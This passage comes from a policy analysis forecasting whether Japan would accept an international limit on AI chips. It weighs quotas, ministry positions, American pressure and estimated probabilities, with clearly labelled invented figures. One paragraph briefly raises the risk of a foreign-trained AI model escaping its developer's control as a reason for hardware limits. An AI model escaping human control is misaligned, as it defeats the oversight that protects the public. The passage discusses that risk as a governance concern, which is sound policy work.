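The government has reasons beyond money for wanting chips. In June 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned that Japan would become an "AI colony" unless it developed the technology faster. He was defending a bill to let companies train AI on personal data, including medical and criminal records, unless the people concerned objected. HotNews' *Guvernul Japoniei se teme că țara va deveni o „colonie AI”*, which relays a Reuters report, does not connect his remark with chips, but it describes state support for SoftBank, the cloud company Sakura Internet and chipmakers as part of the effort to expand Japan's own computing capacity.

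The warning gained force that same month, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Masaaki Taira, a former Japanese cybersecurity minister, compared the suspension to a closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. He said oil importers could hold out for several months, but access to an AI model would stop at once.

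Even so, the ruling party doesn't recommend building everything at home. Its May white paper advised Japan to concentrate on its strengths. Taira, who was deputy head of the group behind the paper, argues that a wholly Japanese AI system would still need imported processors and rare earths, and that Japanese companies would find it extremely hard to compete directly with models such as Google's Gemini. He would rather put public and private money into AI for robots, drones and vehicles, and into specialised models for fields such as medicine. He wants Japan to have its own systems for defence and intelligence.

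Nishikawa takes a similar view. He told Nippon.com that Japan needed both autonomy, or some control over the technology it relies on, and indispensability, or supplying parts that others can't do without. He said its companies and researchers should have a place in each layer of AI, from chips to applications, or Japan would lose track of developments in the field.

This makes a chip limit less threatening than the phrase "AI colony" suggests. A limit would end a government's chance of catching up with the largest American models. It would do less harm to a government that wanted a strong position in robots and specialised models, though these also take computing power to train. That government would worry mainly about who controlled the limit. Under the MIRI draft, Washington would share control with Beijing, so Japan would depend on decisions made by two foreign governments instead of one.

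### An illustrative quota

The numbers in this example are invented because no published proposal gives a figure for an output cap. Suppose the world's factories make 100 units of AI chips in 2026, all by established producers. For 2029, the established producers plan 156 units and Rapidus plans 4, a total of 160. Governments then agree to hold output at the 2026 level and have to divide it up.

Under the first rule, each producer keeps its share of past output. Rapidus made nothing in 2026, so it gets nothing. The second rule sets aside 4 units for newcomers and gives the established producers 96. Rapidus could receive all 4, or less if another new company had a claim. The third rule cuts every producer's plan for 2029 by the same proportion. The plans total 160 units and the limit is 100, so each plan is cut by 37.5 percent, which leaves Rapidus with 2.5 units.

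To estimate tool sales, suppose also that a tenth of the 2026 tools wear out each year. By 2029 the established producers would have working tools for 70 units. The industry would have to buy tools for another 90 units to reach 160 without a cap, but would buy enough for 30 with one. Japanese companies have about 30 percent of the equipment market, so they would supply tools for 27 units without a cap and 9 with one.

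| Rule (invented figures) | Established producers, 2029 | Rapidus, 2029 | New tools bought, 2027–29 | Of which Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 156 | 4 | 90 | 27 |
| Shares by past output | 100 | 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Reserve of 4 for newcomers | 96 | Up to 4 | 30 | 9 |
| Equal cuts to plans | 97.5 | 2.5 | 30 | 9 |

Tool sales would fall by two-thirds under all three rules, because they depend on the size of the cap and hardly at all on who holds the quotas. Japanese negotiators could win a generous reserve for Rapidus and still get a bad deal for Tokyo Electron. Makers of photoresist and wafers would suffer less than toolmakers, since factories use up these materials with every chip. Their sales of materials for AI chips would be 37.5 percent lower than without a cap, but no lower than in 2026.

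The example probably overstates the damage to toolmakers. It covers only tools for AI chips, but these companies also sell tools for making phone, car and memory chips, and earn money from servicing. Chipmakers also replace working tools to make better chips. If the cap counted chips, producers would want to fill their quotas with the fastest ones and would keep buying new tools. If the cap counted computing power, as the MIRI draft does when it measures clusters, they would have much less reason to upgrade.

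The wording of the rule could matter as much to Rapidus as the rule itself. If negotiators applied equal cuts to actual 2026 output instead of planned output, its share would again be zero. Using plans would tempt everyone to exaggerate. If Rapidus claimed it would make 8 units and nobody else changed their figures, its share would rise from 2.5 to about 4.9. Other governments would want proof, and the delay announced in December would count against Rapidus. Japan's simplest request might be a later base year, when Rapidus could have some output.

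If quotas belonged to companies, TSMC could use part of its quota in Japan. If they belonged to countries, its second Kumamoto plant would have no past output before the end of 2028, so it would have to compete with Rapidus for a share of the reserve.

A reserved quota might even help Rapidus. Buyers who wanted 160 units and could get only 100 would be much less selective about their supplier, which might end the company's shortage of customers. Its standard chips for cars and robots might fall outside the cap, but they are not expected to bring in the large orders.

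### The case for accepting a limit

Japan's weak position in AI is also a reason to consider a limit, since it has less to lose from a slower race than the leading countries. Its share of the world chip market has fallen from about 50 percent in the 1980s to less than 10 percent, according to Khaleej Times, and its AI developers are far behind American ones.

How much of this advantage Japan got would depend on the form of the limit. An output cap would leave existing chips where they are and make new ones scarce, so the richest American companies could keep their lead and outbid Japanese buyers. A cluster-size limit would hold the leaders back more, because they own the largest clusters. The output cap would also hurt Japanese manufacturers most, so it is the worst of the three forms for Japan.

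A limit could also reduce dangers that Japan can't deal with alone. Its planned penalties would do nothing about a model that a foreign company trained and kept for its own use, even if the model escaped the company's control. Takaichi has described loss of control as a cross-border security problem. An international limit on hardware is one of the few measures that could stop a company from training such a model in the first place. But if inspections failed to find large clusters hidden in other countries, Japan would give up chips and remain exposed to these dangers.

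Some Japanese industries might welcome less competition for chips. Nishikawa said that chipmakers were being drawn towards AI data centres, and that Japan had to keep AI from taking all the chips meant for industry. He was explaining why the government had opened its subsidies for older types of chip to projects costing less than ¥30 billion, so he was arguing for more production, not a cap on AI chips. But a cap could free some factory space, memory and engineers for the carmakers and machine builders he had in mind.

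Japan would also have bargaining power. A cap would be weaker without its toolmakers, so Tokyo could ask for something in return for joining, such as a reserve for newcomers, a seat on the governing council or guaranteed access to advanced models. Japan's growth strategy aims to make the country indispensable, and the government's overview of the strategy lists this alongside autonomy as a basis for investment. A treaty that relied on Japanese export licences would let Tokyo use that indispensability in diplomacy. This bargaining power will shrink over time, because Chinese toolmakers are improving and each year of sales equips more factories.

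### Who would take which side

No Japanese ministry or company appears to have taken a public position on a chip limit. Their budgets, businesses and past statements give some idea of what their initial positions would be.

| Body | Likely position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METI | Against an output cap, unless it protected Rapidus and Kumamoto | Its subsidies, shareholding and loan guarantees |
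| Digital minister and growth council | Against | The "AI colony" warning, and the plan for five years of intensive investment |
| Defence Ministry | Against, or in favour of a military exemption | Plans to use AI in collecting military data and making decisions |
| Finance Ministry | Open to less spending, but wary of losses on Rapidus | Promise to examine investment requests strictly |
| Foreign Ministry | Likely to follow Washington | American-led declarations on supply chains |
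| Officials working on AI safety | More open than most | Penalties in the draft AI law |
| Rapidus and toolmakers | Against an output cap, though a reserve could win over Rapidus | Dependence on AI orders and new factories |
| SoftBank and Sakura Internet | Against stockpile and cluster-size limits | State-backed expansion of computing capacity |
| Carmakers and machine builders | Possibly in favour of a cap | METI's concern about their chip supply |

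The evidence of opposition to a limit is strongest for METI, which has put trillions of yen into expanding production. METI would also probably have to administer a limit, so it could shape the terms even if Japan joined over its objections. The opponents also have the support of the prime minister, who chairs the growth council and has made Rapidus central to her plans for the chip industry.

A chip limit would have fewer and less certain supporters. The Finance Ministry has a general reason to want spending restraint, since ministries requested a record total of more than ¥143 trillion for fiscal 2027, including ¥36.6 trillion for debt costs. Jiji Press reported that the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said investments must contribute to growth and attract private money. That is an argument for choosing projects carefully, but it has little bearing on AI chips. The ministry would also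 have to cover Rapidus's guaranteed loans if a treaty left the company unable to repay them.

The officials who drafted the AI penalties are worried about dangerous models, but they rejected restrictions on AI development itself. Carmakers are the most speculative entry in the table, because the evidence comes from a METI official describing their needs. Many carmakers also want advanced AI chips for their own vehicles, so they might prefer building more factories to capping existing factories.

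Japan could have more to lose from a limit as the government spends more on its chip industry. The intensive investment period runs to March 2032. If a proposal reached Tokyo in late 2028, TSMC would be about to open its second plant in Japan and Rapidus would be trying to deliver its first AI chips, with METI guaranteeing most of Rapidus's bank debt. Any quota based on 2026 output would then threaten factories that the government had already paid for.

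## How much does the voluntary record tell us about a chip limit?

Japan's voluntary approach to AI rules should shift a forecast of its stance on a chip limit only slightly, because Japan would probably have built much the same record even if it were willing to accept a limit. The record does seem to point toward resistance, since a government that avoids binding AI companies at home might also avoid binding its chip industry abroad. Japan's spending on chip factories also gives it a reason to resist an output cap. Pressure from the United States has been a better guide to Japan's past decisions on chips, though it works only under some conditions.

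### Does soft law on AI imply soft law on chips?

Japan has preferred voluntary AI rules since at least 2016, under several prime ministers. The government left penalties out of the AI Promotion Act mainly because it feared falling further behind, and that fear applies at least as strongly to chips. The best evidence that this preference would extend to chip limits comes from the working group behind the draft amendment. In November 2026 its members proposed penalties but still called regulating AI development as such "not appropriate", and a chip limit would regulate AI development itself.

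The argument against predicting Japan's stance on chip limits from its voluntary AI rules is that those rules cover how companies develop and use AI, whereas chip rules belong to trade and security policy, where Japan has had binding export law since 1949. Different officials are also in charge. The Cabinet Office prepares AI law for the Diet, METI licenses exports, and the Foreign Ministry would negotiate a treaty. The best evidence for this argument is that METI issued its binding ordinance on chipmaking tools in May 2023, the same month G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process.

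The division between ministries is less clear-cut than this suggests. METI also helps write the voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, and the prime minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters and the growth council. A proposal as serious as a chip limit would almost certainly reach her, and she would weigh it with the same priorities she brings to AI rules.

The United States combines even softer AI rules with even harder chip rules than Japan does. President Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 his Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in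 data centres abroad. A government can therefore dislike rules on AI and still regulate AI hardware strictly. But the American restrictions, like Japan's 2023 controls, limit what foreign customers can get and leave companies at home free to own as many chips as they can afford. They don't show that a government with soft AI rules would cap its own industry.

Japan's AI rules and its chip policy share a motive, economic growth, and the budget shows the strength of that motive more directly than the guidelines do. METI has decided to give Rapidus about ¥2.4 trillion in research aid. Given that decision, METI's preference for voluntary codes adds little evidence about its likely view of an output cap.

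### A worked example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Japan has a 40 percent chance of accepting some binding chip limit. Suppose also that the chance it would have built its voluntary record is 80 percent if it would accept a limit and 95 percent if it would refuse.

Suppose 1,000 versions of Japan receive the same proposal. In 400 of them the government accepts, and 320 of those have the voluntary record. In the other 600 it refuses, and 570 of those have the record. So 890 versions have the record, as the real Japan does, and 320 of them accept. Taking the record into account lowers the chance of acceptance from 40 percent to about 36 percent.

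The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 40 percent chance of acceptance means odds of 2 to 3. Dividing 80 by 95 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, and multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 0.56 to 1, or 36 percent. Evidence twice as likely under acceptance as under refusal would have a ratio of 2, which would turn odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3 and raise the chance to 57 percent.

| Evidence (all figures invented) | Chance of seeing it if Japan would accept | Chance of seeing it if Japan would refuse | Estimate after seeing it, from 40% |
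|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI rules | 80% | 95% | 36% |
| Large subsidies for chip factories | 60% | 90% | 31% |
| Export controls on chipmaking tools | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Evidence twice as likely under acceptance | 80% | 40% | 57% |

Japan's voluntary record is weak evidence of its stance on a binding chip limit, because voluntary rules were common among governments of every kind in 2023. All seven G7 members endorsed the Hiroshima code, including three EU members whose governments were negotiating a binding AI law at the time, and 66 countries and regions have joined the Friends Group. The record would be more informative if voluntary rules were common among governments that favor a chip limit and rare among those that oppose it, or the reverse.

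A government that would never accept a chip limit can still sign a code with no penalties, because signing has almost no consequences for it. The 2023 controls are better evidence because they put some of Japan's export sales at risk, though a government can restrict exports and still refuse to restrict its own factories. That is why the invented probability of seeing the controls, if the government would refuse a chip limit, is as high as 60 percent.

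The Hiroshima code, the Friends Group and the AI Promotion Act all reflect the same preference, so after the first, the others add little. Counting them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 0.84, would lower the estimate to about 28 percent. On these figures, the estimate should be between 28 and 36 percent, probably near the top of that range.

A critic could object that 80 percent is too high, because a government ready to bind its chip industry would usually have been more willing to bind its AI companies too. If the figure were 50 percent, the estimate would fall to 26 percent. It would fall to 20 percent only if about a third of the governments willing to accept a chip limit would have built a voluntary record like Japan's, and the American example makes that hard to believe.

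### Pressure from abroad

*Gaiatsu* is the Japanese word for foreign pressure that brings about domestic change. The Diplomat's *The 2-Level Game in Japan's Agriculture Trade Negotiations* (2023) explains it through the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time and can use an international agreement to overcome resistance at home. For instance, a Japanese minister who wants to open a protected farm market can tell farmers that Washington has left Japan no choice.

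Kent Calder, another political scientist, built a broader theory on this pattern in 1988, when he described Japan as a "reactive state". Such a state can set policy on its own initiative but seldom does, and mostly responds to outside events and demands. Calder traced this partly to the international system and partly to domestic politics, where ministries competed, party factions were strong and the central executive was weak. *Beyond the Gaiatsu Model* (2022) adds that the legacy of the war left Japan sensitive to foreign criticism, and that dependence on foreign markets made it afraid of isolation.

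If Calder's description still holds, Japan will not propose a chip limit, but it may well adapt to one that Washington wants. Two precedents fit this well. Japan adopted the 2023 controls after the United States had adopted its own and asked for help, and in 1987 Japanese chipmakers properly followed MITI's request for output cuts only after the United States imposed tariffs.

The draft amendment fits Calder's theory less well, because Tokyo is preparing legal duties for AI companies while Trump denounces foreign attempts to control the technology. The theory could still cover the amendment if Tokyo is reacting to European and Californian law, or to the release of Claude Mythos Preview. But if any foreign event counts as a stimulus, the theory can explain almost every decision after the fact and predict very few.

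Scholars have argued for decades over how reactive Japan's foreign policy still is. Potter and Sudo's *Japanese Foreign Policy* (2003) reviewed six books and found that some newer approaches could present the policy as innovative and at times strategic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Japan as a Post-Reactive State?* (2003) argued instead that Japan's foreign policy remained reactive even though its economy had changed profoundly.

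Calder revised his earlier account in *Revisiting the reactive state* (Calder, 2023). He argues that globalisation made most states more reactive over the previous decade, but that Japan became less reactive because its prime minister's office had grown stronger. The prime minister's own view therefore matters more to a forecast. Takaichi could use the stronger office to refuse an American request that threatened Rapidus, or to overrule METI if she thought the alliance mattered more.

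### When American pressure has worked

Schoppa (1993), in *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes*, asked why American pressure succeeded on some issues and failed on others. His evidence came from the Structural Impediments Initiative, a set of talks that began in 1989, in which Washington pressed Japan to change a range of domestic policies. He found two ways in which American negotiators could change the politics inside Japan:

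- They could draw more people into a decision that a small group had controlled. This was most likely to work when support for the American demand already existed outside the group.
- They could present the demand as a solution to a problem that Japan already recognised.

A chip limit partly meets these conditions. METI and a few companies dominate chip policy, and the Cabinet Office acknowledges that many Japanese people are anxious about AI. Takaichi has called loss of control over AI a security challenge, so Washington could present a limit on cluster size as a response to it. An output cap would be harder to present that way because METI's main domestic concern is the weakness of Japan's chip industry, which a cap would worsen.

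*The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining* (Schoppa 1999) looks at American trade pressure on Japan from 1977 to 1996. That pressure worked unusually well until the early 1990s. One study of complaints under Section 301, the American law that allows sanctions against unfair trade practices, found Japan more responsive on average than any other major trading partner, including Taiwan and South Korea, which relied much more on the American market. More than 75 percent of the real increase in American sales from Section 301 deals came from trade with Japan.

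The success faded quickly. President Bill Clinton's administration got less from Japan than its predecessors had on every type of demand that Schoppa compared. In February 1994 Clinton let a summit with Japan's prime minister fail because Japan would not accept numerical targets. In May 1995 he threatened prohibitive tariffs on $6 billion worth of luxury cars unless Japan put firm numbers in a deal on cars and parts, and Japan still refused.

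Schoppa doubts that a shift in economic power can explain such an abrupt change. He points instead to three features of the relationship that had once made Japanese officials more willing to give way:

- **Hierarchy.** Officials who began their careers under the American occupation saw Japan as a junior partner and often deferred to Washington. By the early 1990s younger officials were replacing them, and the end of the Cold War had removed the threat that justified the arrangement.
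- **Legitimacy.** Under the old GATT rules a losing country could block a ruling, which gave Washington an excuse for acting alone. The World Trade Organization's stronger procedure took that excuse away.
- **Trust.** Japanese officials came to believe that the United States would turn any number into a promise.

The loss of trust came from a dispute over car parts as well as the one over the 1986 chip arrangement. In 1992 Japanese carmakers said they would aim to buy $19 billion of American-made parts in fiscal 1994. The Japanese government made clear that these were private forecasts. Early in 1994 two of Clinton's senior officials wrote to demand that the Japanese government deliver on the "pledge". Robert Zoellick, an American official under the previous president, said "you can't blame the Japanese for not trusting the U.S."

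American officials also grew distrustful. They complained that when Japan removed one import barrier, another seemed to appear behind it, so they wanted numbers they could check. Schoppa notes, however, that Japan carefully carried out the formal rule changes it had agreed to. This suggests that in a chip treaty, Japan may be more reliable in keeping promises the government can carry out itself, such as issuing licences or keeping a register, than promises that depend on private companies reaching a figure. An output cap would fall between the two, because officials could enforce it only after the Diet gave them power over production.

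Schoppa's findings warrant caution because they come from trade disputes between two countries, the comparable data on Section 301 end in 1992, and he acknowledges that the later cases were few. American pressure also seems to have worked again in 2023. Perhaps China now serves as the alliance's common adversary, as the Soviet Union once did. Or perhaps Tokyo already wanted to keep advanced tools out of Chinese weapons programmes and needed little persuading. Outsiders can't tell which, because the terms of the January 2023 understanding are secret.

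### What Washington is asking for now

In 2026, Japan still depends on the United States for its defence and on American companies for most of the advanced AI it uses, so the hierarchy has not disappeared, but trust is weaker. Tokyo expected stronger American support when Beijing retaliated over Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, but analysts quoted in The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026) thought Washington had held back. Later that month, the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) attributed Tokyo's promotion of its own technology abroad to fears of foreign curbs on software.

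The legitimacy of American pressure is also disputed. The MATCH Act would apply American rules to allies' toolmakers if their governments missed a deadline. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in the Chinese state-run Global Times, which cites Reuters. Japan has not publicly protested.

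The purpose of the American demands matters more for a forecast. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), in the version that went to committee in April, begins by stating that the United States and its allies have an advantage in the technologies behind advanced chips. The sponsors want to prevent adversaries from buying tools they cannot build themselves, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). Neither keeping that advantage nor blocking those purchases requires the United States or Japan to make fewer chips.

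Estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast from October 2026, help explain why Washington might be reluctant to propose a limit on itself. One speaker, who warned that everyone's numbers are hazy, put American computing capacity at more than 30 million H100-equivalents. He put China's at about one million in Chinese-designed chips at home and almost another million that it can reach remotely. That gives the United States roughly fifteen times as much, and it would give up most of that lead under an equal ceiling. The podcast also suggests that China could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing about 90 immersion lithography machines a year. If so, an American government might eventually see more value in a mutual limit, though it might prefer to cut off the machines.

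The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A chip limit could easily be one of the regulations he ruled out.

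For now, American pressure gives Japan a reason to restrict its customers but not itself. If Washington began to support mutual limits, a forecast of Japan's stance would have to change quickly.

### Forecasts for four designs

Each percentage below is a judgement of the chance that Japan would sign within two years of a formal request. The percentages don't come from a survey or model, and they don't depend on the invented 40 percent. They don't account for how likely the request is, and ratification could take much longer.

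| Design | Chance that Japan accepts | Main reasons | Confidence | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement that allies may join at Washington's request | 65% | American pressure, and limits on the two leading AI powers; but a Chinese say over Japanese exports | Low | Up: a council seat and a reserve for new chipmakers. Down: quotas set by past output |
| US-led arrangement among suppliers to restrict sales to outsiders | 85% | The 2023 precedent and METI's existing powers | Fairly high | Down: a strict ban on servicing Chinese fabs, or Congress dropping the MATCH Act |
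| Multilateral cap without Washington | 5% | Cost to Japanese industry, friction with its main ally, and no limit on the largest owner of chips | High | Up: public American approval, with Taiwan and South Korea taking part |
| Voluntary reporting of chip stocks | 75% | Close to the Hiroshima framework, and cheap for the government | Medium | Down: publication of each company's holdings, or American objections |

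The estimate for a US–China agreement is an average of two cases that differ widely. If the agreement contained a register and a cluster-size limit but no output cap, 70 percent seems reasonable. If it contained an output cap that allowed Rapidus little or no production, 45 percent seems more realistic. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production caps, so the 45 percent has a weight of one quarter and the 70 percent a weight of three quarters. The result is about 64 percent, rounded to 65 in the table.

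Refusing would be risky for Japan in that case, because it imports most of its AI chips, many of them American designs, and Washington could make access to them depend on joining. Tokyo could also use foreign pressure (*gaiatsu*) to justify joining at home, and could tell chipmakers that even the two superpowers had accepted limits. But it would have to accept Beijing's vote on some exports during a bitter dispute over Taiwan. Confidence is low mainly because no American request to Japan since the war offers a good comparison.

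The high estimate for a US-led supplier arrangement applies if members only restrict sales to outsiders. It falls to perhaps 30 percent if they also set production quotas for their own manufacturers, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. METI would then have to limit output at plants it subsidises while China, outside the arrangement, expanded its own, as South Korean firms did in the 1980s.

Japan's recent contacts with other middle powers do little to make a cap without Washington more likely. News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* reports that on 28 October Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI. Like the approaches to India and Malaysia, this gives Tokyo more partners in technology. None of these governments appears to have asked Japan to make or hold fewer chips, and Japan didn't even sign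 the Paris Call, which had no penalties.

The voluntary record is strong evidence of Japan's stance on only one design, voluntary reporting of chip stocks, because that would closely resemble what Japan already does. But a voluntary count would have the same kinds of gaps as the Hiroshima reports, so Japan could readily accept this design and still have no total that another government would rely on in a binding limit.
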